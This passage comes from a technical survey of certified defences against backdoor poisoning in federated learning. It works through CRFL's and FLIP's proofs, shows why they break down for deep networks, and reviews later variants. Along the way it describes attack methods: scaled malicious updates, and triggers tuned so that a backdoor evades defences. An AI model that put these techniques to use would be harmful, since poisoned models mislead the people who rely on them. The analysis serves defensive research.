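The method adds noise to the model. If the poisoned and clean models differ by much less than the noise, a noisy copy of one looks almost like a noisy copy of the other, so a prediction that most noisy copies agree on must be the same for both.

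### Noise in training, votes in prediction

In round $t$ the server averages the updates as in FedAvg and gets a model $w_t$. It clips this whole model, not the separate updates, to a length $\rho_t$ and adds noise:

$$\tilde w_t = \mathrm{clip}(w_t) + \epsilon_t .$$

Each entry of $\epsilon_t$ is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The clients start the next round from $\tilde w_t$. After the last round, $T$, the server clips the model but adds no noise yet.

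To classify a test input, the server creates 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, has each copy vote for a label, and returns the label with the most votes. The vote shares only estimate what infinitely many copies would give, so the server subtracts a safety margin from the winner's share to get a lower bound $p_A$, and adds one to the runner-up's share to get an upper bound $p_B$. With 1,000 copies and an error tolerance of 0.1%, the margin is about 0.059. If $p_A$ does not exceed $p_B$, the server abstains.

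### From the trigger to a distance between models

The attackers all attack together in one round and behave honestly before and after it. In that round, they train on partly poisoned batches and scale up the result. The table lists the quantities involved and their values for MNIST.

| Symbol | Meaning | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | the attacker's weight in the average | 1/20 |
| $\gamma$ | scale factor on the malicious update | 10 |
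| $\tau$ | local training steps per round | 30 |
| $\eta$ | learning rate | 0.001 |
| $f$ | poisoned share of each batch | 5/100 |
| $\lVert\delta\rVert$ | length of the change the trigger makes to an example | 0.1 |
| $L_z$ | most the gradient can change per unit of change in an example | 4.12 |
| $\sigma$ | standard deviation of the noise | 0.01 |
| $\rho_t$ | length to which the server clips the model in round $t$ | $0.1t + 2$ |

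At any fixed parameters, poisoning changes the batch gradient by at most $f L_z \lVert\delta\rVert$. After one step, though, the attacker's model differs from the one honest training would have produced, so the next step starts from different parameters in the two runs.

Here the proof needs the loss to be convex in the parameters and smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of parameter change. It also needs $\eta \le 1/\beta$. Under these conditions, an ordinary gradient step never moves two models further apart. Each poisoned step therefore adds its own error without enlarging the earlier ones, and the gap grows in proportion to the number of steps. On a non-convex loss, a step can also multiply the existing gap.

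Xie and colleagues bound the attacker's local drift by $2\eta\tau f L_z \lVert\delta\rVert$. (Adding up the errors directly gives half of that, so the factor 2 is unnecessary.) Scaling and averaging multiply the drift by $g\gamma$, and the honest updates cancel. For one attacker, the poisoned model $w'$ and the clean model $w$ satisfy

$$\lVert w - w' \rVert \;\le\; 2\,g\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,f\,L_z\,\lVert\delta\rVert .$$

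With the MNIST values the right-hand side is about 0.0006. For $R$ identical attackers it is $R$ times as large.

### From a distance to a label

The next step is to measure how well the noise hides this distance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions is the average, over draws from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's density to the second's. It is zero when the distributions are identical. For two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, it equals $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Clipping two models to the same maximum length cannot increase the distance between them, so this formula bounds the divergence right after the poisoned round.

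In later rounds every client is honest, and the same procedure runs on both models. However far apart training takes them, clipping leaves both within $\rho_t$ of the origin, so their centres are at most $2\rho_t$ apart when the server adds noise. The two clouds of possible models then overlap, and the overlap destroys some of the information about which run a model came from. A general theorem on noisy processes turns this into a contraction: each clean round multiplies the KL divergence by at most

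$$2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $z$. The argument uses only the clipping and the noise, so it holds for any architecture and any loss.

The voting step doesn't depend on the architecture either. The winning label is the same for both models if the KL divergence between their noisy copies is at most

$$K = -\ln\!\big(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\big).$$

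Vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1 give $K \approx 0.316$. The server measures these shares on its own model, which may be poisoned, and uses them to infer that the clean model would have made the same prediction.

Setting the divergence equal to $K$ and solving for the length of the trigger gives the certified radius. For one attacker who acts in round $t_a$,

$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{K/2}}{g\,\gamma\,\tau\,\eta\,f\,L_z}\;\prod_{t=t_a+1}^{T}\big(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma)-1\big)^{-1/2}.$$

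With the MNIST values, $p_A = 0.7$, $p_B = 0.1$ and no contraction, the radius is about 1.29. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the safety margins leave $p_A$ at 0.941 and $p_B$ at 0.059, which limits the radius to about 1.99. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white two-by-two-pixel patch on a black background has length 2, just outside that limit.

### What the radius leaves out

For logistic regression, Xie and colleagues derive a closed form for the data constant, $L_z = \sqrt{2 + 2\rho + \rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the clipping length in the attack round. On MNIST the attack comes in round ten, where $\rho = 3$, so $L_z = \sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$. The derivation changes only the input, but a backdoor attacker also changes the label. In the experiments, every poisoned digit was labeled 0.

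The radius covers the trigger pattern but omits the label change, which has a larger effect on the gradient. Switching the label changes the gradient $x^\top(p - q)$ by $\sqrt 2\,\lVert x\rVert$. For an input of length 1 that is 1.41, while the constant allows a change of only 4.12 × 0.1 = 0.41 for the trigger pattern. The general theorem can cover label changes, but only with a different constant from the one used in the experiments.

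The proof of the closed form also assumes that inputs have length at most 1. Scaling every pixel to between 0 and 1 does not ensure this, and a typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9. If inputs can have length up to $B$, the constant becomes $\sqrt{2 + 2B\rho + B^2\rho^2}$, which is about 28 for $B = 9$ and $\rho = 3$. The radius then shrinks from 1.29 to 0.19, even without accounting for the label change. Including the label change for an image of length 9 leaves no certified radius at these vote shares.

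In the proof's clean run, the attacker trains honestly but still multiplies its update by $\gamma$. Xie and colleagues argue that this is harmless because it amounts to a higher learning rate for one client. Without this scaling in the clean run, the two runs would differ even with a trigger of length zero, because the attacker's update would be ten times larger in the poisoned run. The certificate therefore doesn't compare the poisoned model with the one that ordinary FedAvg would have produced.

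The last difficulty is that the contraction argument compares distributions over all the models that the training noise could have produced, whereas the server gets its votes by training one model and adding fresh noise to it 1,000 times. Even if clean and poisoned training have identical distributions of outcomes, a particular clean model and a particular poisoned model can vote differently. Strictly, the contraction result applies to votes that each come from a separately trained model.

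Convexity closes this gap for logistic regression. If both runs use the same noise and batches, honest gradient steps, averaging and clipping never increase the distance between the two models, so the distance after the poisoned round still bounds the distance at the end. The certificate then holds for a single trained model, with every contraction factor replaced by 1 and $\sigma$ denoting the voting noise. This argument fails for deep networks because honest training can move two nearby models further apart.

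### What the experiments measured

Xie and colleagues used logistic regression in all their experiments. The data were MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten digits and letters in 47 classes) and about 1.8 million loan records from the lender Lending Club. They split the loan records among clients by US state. The loan model predicts one of nine loan statuses, and the backdoor trigger raises two values in an applicant's record of overdue accounts.

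More training noise gave larger certified radii and lower accuracy. The noise added for voting reduced accuracy only slightly. The radius shrank with more attackers, a larger scale factor or a larger poisoned share of each batch. It grew with the number of clients because each attacker then had less weight. Results were similar on test inputs with and without the trigger.

These trends follow from the formula. Xie and colleagues calculated each radius from the measured vote shares and did not search for the smallest trigger that would change a prediction. The curves therefore show how much the formula certifies on real data, but do not show how tight it is. They also kept the voting noise at 0.01 while raising the training noise. The convexity argument above depends on the voting noise, so it does not support the larger radii for a single trained model.

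They measured the distance between models directly by training a clean model on MNIST alongside poisoned ones, with an attack in round 20, 40 or 60. In the rounds after each attack, honest training reduced the distance between the clean and poisoned models.

### Why more rounds do not enlarge the radius

Every contraction factor is below 1, so the formula implies the radius grows without limit as clean rounds accumulate. In the experiments, extra rounds raised certified accuracy but didn't change the largest certified radius. Accuracy probably rose because the vote margins are wider when the model is better trained.

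Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical issues in computing $\Phi$, but exact arithmetic would not help. The clipping length $\rho$ was at least 2 and the noise $\sigma$ was 0.01, so $\rho/\sigma$ was at least 200. At a ratio of 200, the factor differs from 1 only after more than 8,000 decimal places.

Contraction becomes useful only when the ratio is close to 1, and the noise is then much larger than the model. A Gaussian noise vector with $D$ entries has length close to $\sigma\sqrt{D}$. The table compares this length with the clipping length for MNIST logistic regression, which has 7,850 parameters, and for ResNet-18, which has about 11.2 million.

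| $\rho/\sigma$ | Factor per clean round | Growth of radius over 100 rounds | Noise length ÷ $\rho$, 7,850 parameters | Noise length ÷ $\rho$, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 (to over 8,000 places) | none | 0.44 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 1.14 times | 30 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 10 times | 44 | 1,700 |

In practice, the certificate depends on the distance created in the poisoned round and the noise that masks it, and later rounds have almost no effect.

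### Clipping the update instead of limiting the trigger

CRFL needs convexity in the poisoned round because it works out how far a trigger of a given size can push the attacker's training. If the server clips every update to length $C$, it can skip that calculation. Both runs start the attack round from the same model, so the honest clients send the same updates in both, and one malicious client among $n$ with equal weights can shift the average by at most the familiar $2C/n$. The divergence after adding noise is then at most

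$$\frac{(2C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2C^2}{n^2\sigma^2}.$$

This bound does not depend on the loss function, trigger size, label or scale factor. It holds for any update the attacker might send and for any architecture.

Take $C = 1$, $n = 100$ and vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1. The averages differ by at most 0.02, and requiring the divergence to stay below 0.316 gives

$$\sigma \;\ge\; \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.316}} \approx 0.025 .$$

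KL divergence makes this slightly pessimistic. For two Gaussians that differ only in their centres, the exact condition is $\sigma \ge 2d/(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B))$, where $d$ is the distance between the centres. This gives a minimum $\sigma$ of 0.022.

If the server certifies straight after the poisoned round, it can vote with noisy copies of one trained model, because the two runs share everything up to that round. This certificate guarantees that no single client could have changed the prediction by poisoning the latest round. Covering an attack in an earlier round is harder because the server must add noise in every round and vote with separately trained models, which would mean 1,000 training runs at CRFL's vote count. The divergence cannot grow in the honest rounds, so $\sigma = 0.025$ is still enough. An attacker who returns in many rounds adds a new divergence each time, and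 differential privacy provides a way to track the total.

### Noise grows with the network

The required $\sigma$ does not depend on the size of the network, but the noise vector gets longer as the network grows. At $\sigma = 0.025$, its length is about 2.2 for logistic regression with 7,850 parameters and about 84 for ResNet-18. Reducing ResNet-18's noise to 2.2 would require about 3,800 clients per round, with only one attacker. If attackers make up a fixed 1% of participants, adding clients does not reduce the noise.

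The linear model tolerates this noise well. Each logit is an inner product with the input, so only the part of the noise that lies along the input matters, and most of the noise lies in other directions. For a digit whose input vector has length 9, the noise in each logit has a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is small compared with the typical gap of several units between the top two logits.

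In a deep network, every layer adds noise to its output in the same way, so later layers also receive noisy inputs. The largest layers of ResNet-18 compute each output from 4,608 inputs. A common initialisation gives their weights a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/4608} \approx 0.021$, so noise of 0.025 is larger than the weights' typical starting values, and the layer's output contains more noise than signal. Training can make the network more tolerant of noise, and connections that bypass layers preserve some of the signal, but a network trained in the usual way would probably lose most of its accuracy.

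Adding noise in every training round can also shrink what the model has learned. If the server clips the global model to length 10 and adds noise of length 84, the next clip scales both the learned part and the noise down to about 12% of their size. A looser clip avoids this but lets the noise accumulate. Without clipping, the noise would reach a standard deviation of 0.25 per weight after 100 rounds, except where training corrects it.

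CRFL's certificate does not cover deep networks, but experiments that applied CRFL to them have found large losses in accuracy. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18. Noise that stopped their attack in most rounds reduced accuracy by nearly half compared with plain FedAvg. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGraM*, used CRFL as a baseline on CIFAR-10 against attackers who try to ruin overall accuracy and can attack in every round. Under three such attacks, CRFL's best accuracy was 68% to 72% with 5% of clients malicious, and 28% to 63% with 15%.

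The damage noise does to a network depends on how the network was trained as well as on the length of the noise. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 models to recognise a secret set of mislabelled images even with noise of standard deviation up to 1 on the parameters. This lowered ordinary test accuracy somewhat, but starting with five epochs of normal training recovered part of the loss. An owner can use the secret images to prove that a stolen model is theirs, and the certificate guarantees that the model keeps recognising them unless someone moves the parameters by more than a stated distance. Such a watermark is technically a backdoor, and an attacker in federated learning could also train a backdoor to survive noise, so a defender cannot assume that noise will erase it.

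### Later certified variants

*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest successor to CRFL. The server gives less weight to clients whose past updates resemble one another, because attackers who share a goal tend to send similar updates. It then takes a weighted geometric median of the updates instead of their average. This median is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the updates. Finally, the server applies CRFL's clipping and noise.

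Zhou and colleagues tested logistic regression on the loan data only. With four attackers among 20 clients, their method reached 76.78% accuracy, against 71.67% for CRFL, and gave every attacker less weight than the average client. Adding more noise still lowered accuracy, from 77.82% at $\sigma = 0.005$ to 68.10% at $\sigma = 0.03$.

The reported radii are much less informative. In the same test, the method's radius was about 24,000 and CRFL's was about 1.06 (the paper lists them as base-10 logarithms, 4.38 and 0.03). The model has 90 input features, each scaled to between 0 and 1, so no trigger can be longer than about 9.5. Both figures are the largest radius for any test input, not typical values.

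The radius formula is CRFL's with the attackers' new, very small weights inserted. CRFL's derivation subtracts two averages that use the same weights, so the honest updates cancel. But here the server computes the weights from the updates, so an attack also changes the honest clients' weights, and the formula has no term for that change. The same objection applies to an experiment in which Xie and colleagues combined CRFL with an ordinary geometric median and also obtained very large radii.

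Two newer approaches come from outside federated learning. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines random training with noise on the test input. It certifies predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker changes both the training data and the test input, whereas CRFL's certificate assumes the test input is unchanged.

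*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) clips a language model's parameters during fine-tuning and adds noise only to its top layers. Its argument that this matches ordinary smoothing is approximate and assumes that clipping rarely alters an update much. CRFL's proof alone would not cover adding noise only to the top layers, because the KL divergence would be infinite if the clean and poisoned models differed at all in a layer without noise.

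The clients would have to freeze the noise-free layers. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the last layer has 5,130 parameters, and noise of 0.025 on each has a total length of only 1.8. The clients would be training a single linear layer on fixed features, for which the loss is convex again.

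## Why do these proofs stop at linear models?

Zhang and colleagues defend FLIP's restriction to a single linear layer in an appendix. They write that existing theory concentrates on linear models because real models are too complex to analyse, and they cite CRFL, Ditto and FLAME, all from 2021.

The restriction to linear models applies to Ditto, partly to CRFL, and least to FLAME. Ditto, by Li, Hu and colleagues, trains a personal model for each client alongside the shared one, and its robustness analysis covers linear problems. Xie and colleagues tested CRFL only on logistic regression, but their theorem covers any model that meets its convexity and smoothness conditions. FLAME, by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, clips updates and takes its noise level from differential privacy, which treats a model as a list of numbers and doesn't require linearity.

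Guarantees for deep networks are possible. Zhang and colleagues cite Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), who train hundreds of federated models and let them vote, which gives a guarantee against malicious clients for any architecture. But the arguments behind FLIP and CRFL face four obstacles when applied to deep networks.

### Layers multiply

In a linear layer, a weight change $\Delta W$ changes the logits by $x\,\Delta W$. Doubling the weight change doubles the logit change, and the contributions of two clients simply add. Even the smallest deep network, with one weight per layer and no activation function, lacks these properties. Its output is

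$$f(x) = w_2 w_1 x .$$

If $w_1$ changes by $a_1$ and $w_2$ by $a_2$, the output changes by

$$\Delta f = (w_2 a_1 + w_1 a_2 + a_1 a_2)\,x .$$

The effect of changing one layer depends on the weight in the other, and the last term appears only when both change.

Let $f = w_2 w_1 x$ be the logit of the attacker's target label, with both weights and the input equal to 1. An honest client sends an update that lowers $w_2$ by 0.5, which reduces the logit from 1 to 0.5. Now suppose an attacker lowers both weights by 3 in the same round, and the server adds the two updates, as in FLIP's proof. The attacker's update alone would make both weights −2 and the logit 4. Adding the honest update changes $w_2$ to −2.5 and the logit to 5, so the honest update now raises the logit by 1. In a one-layer model $f = wx$, an honest update that lowers $w$ by 0.5 would lower the logit by 0.5 whatever the attacker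 did.

FLIP's cancellation still works for the weights, since the defended and undefended models differ by −0.5 in $w_2$ with or without the attack. But the effect of this difference on the logits now depends on what the attacker sent.

The problem grows with depth. In a chain of 18 such layers, raising every weight by 10% multiplies the output by 5.6. Real layers are matrices, and bounds for them often include the product of the layers' norms, where a norm is the most a layer can stretch its input. *Poisoning with Cerberus* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2023) bounds how far a poisoned client moves one layer away from the global model. The upper bound contains the product of the norms of all layers up to that one, which is 1,024 for ten layers of norm 2. The result also limits only the parameters, not the loss.

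### Small gaps can grow

Algorithmic stability theory studies how much a trained model changes when its training data changes slightly. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses it to explain why models trained by stochastic gradient descent do well on unseen data. Bounding the effect of poisoning requires the same kind of calculation.

Take two models $w$ and $w'$ at distance $\delta_t$, and let both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the same examples. If the loss $F$ is smooth with constant $\beta$, the triangle inequality gives

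$$\delta_{t+1} \;\le\; \lVert w - w'\rVert + \eta\,\lVert \nabla F(w) - \nabla F(w')\rVert \;\le\; (1+\eta\beta)\,\delta_t .$$

Convexity removes the growth. Write $d$ for the difference between the models and $g$ for the difference between their gradients. Expanding the square gives

$$\delta_{t+1}^2 = \lVert d\rVert^2 - 2\eta\, d\cdot g + \eta^2 \lVert g\rVert^2 .$$

For a convex smooth loss, $d \cdot g$ is at least $\lVert g\rVert^2/\beta$, so the last two terms sum to at most zero when $\eta \le 2/\beta$, and the distance cannot grow. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some $\gamma > 0$ in every direction, each step with $\eta \le 1/\beta$ multiplies the distance by at most $1 - \eta\gamma$.

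The table shows the largest factor by which an initial gap can grow, for $\eta\beta = 0.05$ and $\eta\gamma = 0.01$.

| Steps | Smooth only | Smooth and convex | Smooth and strongly convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 130 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 17,000 | 1 | 0.13 |

In CRFL's MNIST setting, the poisoned round creates a gap of at most about 0.0006, which noise of 0.01 easily hides. Multiplied by 17,000, the gap is about 10, a thousand times the noise. In FLIP's CIFAR-10 experiments, 200 steps take only five rounds, because a client had 500 images on average and made five passes per round in batches of 64, or about 40 steps. Averaging the clients' models doesn't improve the bound, because the gap may grow by the same factor and in the same direction on every client.

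If the attacker poisons every step, new errors arrive while the old ones grow. Suppose poisoning changes each gradient by at most $e$. Then

$$\delta_{t+1} \le (1+\eta\beta)\,\delta_t + \eta e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_T \le \frac{e}{\beta}\big((1+\eta\beta)^T - 1\big).$$

Under convexity, the total is at most $\eta e T$. After 200 steps at $\eta\beta = 0.05$, the general bound is about 1,700 times larger than this convex bound.

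The two-weight network can produce this growth when trained on one example with input 1 and desired output 1, using the squared loss $\tfrac12(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$ and a step size of 0.05. If one run starts with both weights at 0.0001 and another with both at −0.0001, the gap between their weights grows by almost exactly 5% per step for the first hundred steps. After 300 steps, one run has reached weights (1, 1) and the other (−1, −1), and the gap is 10,000 times its original size.

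The two final networks compute the same function despite this distance, but their average has both weights at zero and outputs zero for every input. The loss is 0 at both solutions and 0.5 halfway between them, so it is not convex.

Other bounds can replace the exponential one. If no gradient is longer than $G$, which clients can ensure by clipping, two runs move apart by at most $2\eta G$ per step, whether or not the loss is convex. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $G = 1$, 200 steps add at most 4. This bound grows linearly, but it assumes that honest steps can separate the runs as much as poisoned ones, and 4 is still 400 times CRFL's noise.

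Hardt and colleagues also proved a theorem for non-convex losses. It requires the step size to shrink at least as fast as $c/t$, where $t$ counts the steps. Growth from step $t_0$ to step $T$ is then at most

$$\prod_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\Big(1+\frac{\beta c}{t}\Big) \;\le\; \Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c},$$

a power of the number of steps instead of an exponential. The proof also relies on chance: if only one example differs between two large datasets, training will probably not reach it for some time, and until then the gap is zero. Neither condition suits federated learning with an attacker. FLIP's experiments used a fixed learning rate, and Wang and colleagues multiplied theirs by 0.998 each round, which takes about 350 rounds to halve it. A malicious client can also poison many examples and start in the first round for which the server selects it.

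Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, lowers the growth factor to $1+\eta(\beta-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the decay rate. To rule out growth, $\mu$ must be at least $\beta$. Wang and colleagues used a decay of 0.0001, which would make almost no difference to the table. They also used momentum, which adds a running total of past gradients to each step. The recursion above does not cover momentum, but *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses it.

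For convex losses, the theory can bound the backdoor loss directly. Hardt and colleagues proved that replacing one of $n$ training examples changes the expected loss on any input by at most

$$\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_t \eta_t ,$$

where $L$ is the greatest length of a gradient. The replacement can be a poisoned example and the input can carry its trigger. For logistic regression on inputs of length 1, $L = \sqrt 2$. With 50,000 examples and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, each poisoned example can therefore lower the expected backdoor loss by at most 0.008, and a hundred can lower it by at most 0.8. The theorem is for one machine that trains on one random example at a time, so FedAvg would need its own version.

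### Honest clients respond to the attack

Write $u_k(w)$ for the update that honest client $k$ sends when it starts from model $w$. After the attack round, the poisoned model $w'_t$ and the clean model $w_t$ differ, and one more honest round gives

$$w'_{t+1} - w_{t+1} = (w'_t - w_t) + \sum_k \frac{s_k}{S}\big(u_k(w'_t) - u_k(w_t)\big).$$

In the attack round itself, the honest clients' terms cancel. In every later round, they can shrink the gap or add to it.

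Which of these happens depends on the honest clients' data. Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labelled copies of the rare inputs that the attacker was mislabelling. The more of these inputs honest clients held, the weaker the attack became on all five tasks tested, including image classification and next-word prediction. Yet the attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of them. The server cannot see the clients' data, so a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the gap stays the same under convexity but can otherwise grow exponentially, as described above.

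Repeated attacks widen the difference between the convex and general bounds. Xie and colleagues suggest extending CRFL to attacks at fixed intervals by treating the gap left by one attack as the starting point for the next. For convex losses, these gaps add, so ten equal attacks create at most ten times the gap of one. Under the general bound, with 40 steps per round and an attack every ten rounds, the first gap can grow by a factor of about 300 million before the second attack.

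### The constants are hard to compute

Computing a certificate requires numerical values for $\beta$ and the other constants. For many deep networks, no finite $\beta$ exists. A weight's gradient can switch on or off when a ReLU's input crosses zero, so two almost identical models can have quite different gradients. Smooth activation functions avoid these jumps, but $\beta$ still depends on how large the weights can become.

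In a deep network, the curvature of the loss can depend strongly on the weights. For a chain of 18 scalar layers with squared loss and an input of 1, the curvature in the direction of one weight is the square of the product of the other 17. If all weights are 1, the curvature is 1. If they are all 1.5, it is $1.5^{34}$, or about 970,000. A curvature bound that covers every model with weights up to 1.5 must be at least that large, even if the weights stay close to 1 throughout training.

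CRFL also requires a constant that bounds how much the gradient can change when an example changes. In 2021, Xie and colleagues called computing this constant efficiently for general neural networks an open question, especially for high-dimensional data. Sampling many gradients only shows that the constant is at least as large as the biggest change found, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

Lyu and colleagues assume that gradients are bounded and Lipschitz-continuous, which they say holds for most deployed models. Their bound helped them see which quantities an attacker should reduce. They did not need exact constants for that, though a defender would.

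### Convex proofs with deep experiments

Some papers prove a theorem under convexity and then test on deep networks. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) does this for an attack. Each compromised client trains a faint, image-sized trigger for every class. The clients then average their triggers, as FedAvg averages models, and add the averaged triggers to their training images.

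The theorem shows that if the attackers' loss is smooth and strongly convex in the trigger, training the trigger for $T$ steps brings the expected loss towards its minimum at a rate of roughly $1/T$. The proof omits the algorithm's momentum and uses a shrinking learning rate. In the experiments, Hao and colleagues trained the triggers with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each pixel, and attacked a ResNet-18.

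The convexity assumption is false for ResNet-18. A strongly convex function eventually grows at least quadratically with the size of its input, but a trained ResNet-18 is built from ReLUs and linear operations, so its logits, and therefore its cross-entropy loss, grow at most linearly with the size of the trigger. The theorem might still describe training within a small region, but this would need a separate proof.

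The attack still worked on CIFAR-10. With 30 of 100 clients compromised, the triggers succeeded 88.83% of the time on average, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 89.87%. This result matters whether or not the theorem applies, because an attacker needs only one method that works on the target network.

A defender, by contrast, needs the proof to cover attacks that no one has tried in experiments. If the proof's assumptions fail for the deployed network, it doesn't cover those attacks, as with FLIP's deep-network results. A convex proof is still a full guarantee for models that meet its conditions, such as a linear layer trained on frozen features. For a deep network, it gives a reason to expect that a method will help, and experiments can then test that expectation.

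### From adversarial examples to backdoors

The theorem of Wang and colleagues that links adversarial examples to nearby backdoors raises a more general objection. It holds under these conditions:

- The network is fully connected, uses ReLU activations, and has layers of norm at most 1.
- For each of the $N$ rare inputs that the attacker wants misclassified, some change of length less than $\varepsilon$ already makes the network output the attacker's label.
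- At some layer, the vectors that the layer receives for all the clean and rare inputs considered are linearly independent. The layer must be at least as wide as the number of inputs.

The proof changes only that layer's weight matrix, from $W$ to $W'$. Let $h$ be the vector that the layer receives for an input, and $\tilde h$ the vector it would receive for the adversarially altered version. The new matrix has to satisfy

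$$W'h = Wh \ \text{ for clean inputs}, \qquad W'h = W\tilde h \ \text{ for rare inputs}.$$

For a rare input, the later layers then receive exactly what the adversarial example would have given them, so the network outputs the attacker's label. For clean inputs, nothing changes. Linear independence guarantees a solution, and the smallest one satisfies

$$\lVert W - W'\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt N}{\rho},$$

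where $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by all the vectors $h$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 25 rare inputs and $\rho = 5$, a change of 0.1 is enough. If a rare input looks almost the same as a clean one at that layer, $\rho$ is close to zero and the bound becomes useless. Wang and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that this construction needs a larger change when rare and clean inputs are closer together. That favours attackers who pick unusual inputs.

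Lyu and colleagues used the same relationship to design an attack. They adjusted the trigger until the existing model came close to giving the target label, which reduces $\varepsilon$ and therefore the change in weights that the backdoor requires. The attack evaded all 13 defences they tested, on three datasets.

If the attacker targets a single input $x$ and doesn't mind disturbing other predictions, the argument no longer needs a wide first layer. Provided that layer has norm at most 1, changing it by at most $\varepsilon/\lVert x\rVert$ makes the network give $x$ the same output as its adversarial version, where $\varepsilon$ is the length of the adversarial change. For a digit image of length 9 and an adversarial change of length 1, this bound is 0.11. No certificate that protects the network's prediction on that image against every weight change up to a fixed length can therefore cover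 lengths above 0.11.

### Why detection is hard

Wang and colleagues also proved that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked would give fast solutions to a large family of problems for which none is known. In the proof, the defender has a ReLU network and a correct reference function, and must decide whether the two agree on every input with coordinates between 0 and 1.

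The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition can be met in any of three ways. Wang and colleagues convert the list into a ReLU network that outputs a positive number for some input if the conditions can all be met, and zero for every input if they cannot. The reference function is always zero, so deciding whether the network ever disagrees with it is equivalent to solving the 3-SAT problem.

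This worst-case result about exact agreement rules out a fast method that works on every network, but many real backdoors may be easy to find. For example, FLIP's trigger inversion finds useful approximations of simple patches.

A second proposition is that backdoors can lie in regions so small that gradient-based searches will almost certainly miss them. The printed example doesn't show this, because it places the backdoor where the average coordinate is at least 0.5, and a uniformly random input lands there half the time. Raising the threshold to 0.75 fixes the example, since the probability is then at most $e^{-n/8}$ for inputs with $n$ coordinates. Outside that region both functions are constant, so their gradients are zero and can't guide a search.

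### Which guarantees this limits

Wang and colleagues conclude from the first theorem that certifying robustness to backdoors is at least as hard as certifying robustness to adversarial examples. This applies to guarantees about the weights alone, such as one that no model within a certain distance of the trained model contains a backdoor. The detection result similarly limits attempts to certify a finished model as clean by inspecting it.

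Neither result rules out a guarantee based on limiting a client's influence on training. For example, if the server discards everything one client sends, that client provably cannot change any prediction. This holds even if the network has adversarial examples for every image and backdoored weights lie very close to the trained ones, because nothing the client sends affects the weights.

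## Can a deep network be treated as linear in its parameters?

FLIP's bound on the change in loss holds for any softmax classifier if $a$ is the true change in its logits. For a deep network, we still need to derive $a$ from the training data. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough region, so we can approximate the network by its tangent at the current weights. The single-layer proof then applies with an error that depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the network curves.

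### One gradient step

Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits on input $x$ with respect to the parameters, with one row per class. By the chain rule, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on a training example $z_j$ with label vector $q_j$ is $J(z_j)^\top(p(z_j)-q_j)$. One step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w = -\eta \sum_j J(z_j)^\top\big(p(z_j)-q_j\big).$$

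To first order, the logits on $x$ change by $J(x)\,\Delta w$, so

$$a(x) \approx -\eta \sum_j K(x,z_j)\,\big(p(z_j)-q_j\big), \qquad K(x,z) = J(x)\,J(z)^\top .$$

The function $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. For each pair of inputs $x$ and $z$, it gives a small matrix that describes how a gradient step on $z$ changes the logits on $x$. If the network's gradients on the two inputs are perpendicular, a small step on one leaves the other's logits unchanged.

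In a linear layer, each logit depends on its own column of weights, and its derivative with respect to that column is the input. The kernel is then the inner product $x \cdot z$ times the identity matrix, and the formula becomes the one in FLIP's proof. The formula is exact here because the kernel of a linear layer doesn't depend on the weights.

The kernel of a deep network depends on its weights. For the two-weight network $f = w_2 w_1 x$, the kernel is $(w_1^2 + w_2^2)\,xz$, which equals $2xz$ when both weights are 1. The attack described earlier moves both weights to −2, which changes the kernel to $8xz$.

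### The error in the tangent

Let $H$ be an upper bound on the curvature of every logit, meaning the spectral norm of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the parameters). By Taylor's theorem, when the parameters change by $\Delta w$, the linear approximation of the change in a logit is off by at most $\tfrac12 H\lVert\Delta w\rVert^2$. Doubling $\Delta w$ doubles the linear approximation but quadruples the error bound.

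FLIP's comparison brings in a second error. The honest client computes its gradients at the model that starts the round. The server then adds the defence's contribution $\Delta w$ to a model that already includes the malicious update. If those two models are a distance $D$ apart, the gradient of a logit can differ between them by up to $HD$. The total error per logit is then at most

$$e = H\,\lVert\Delta w\rVert\,\big(D + \tfrac12\lVert\Delta w\rVert\big).$$

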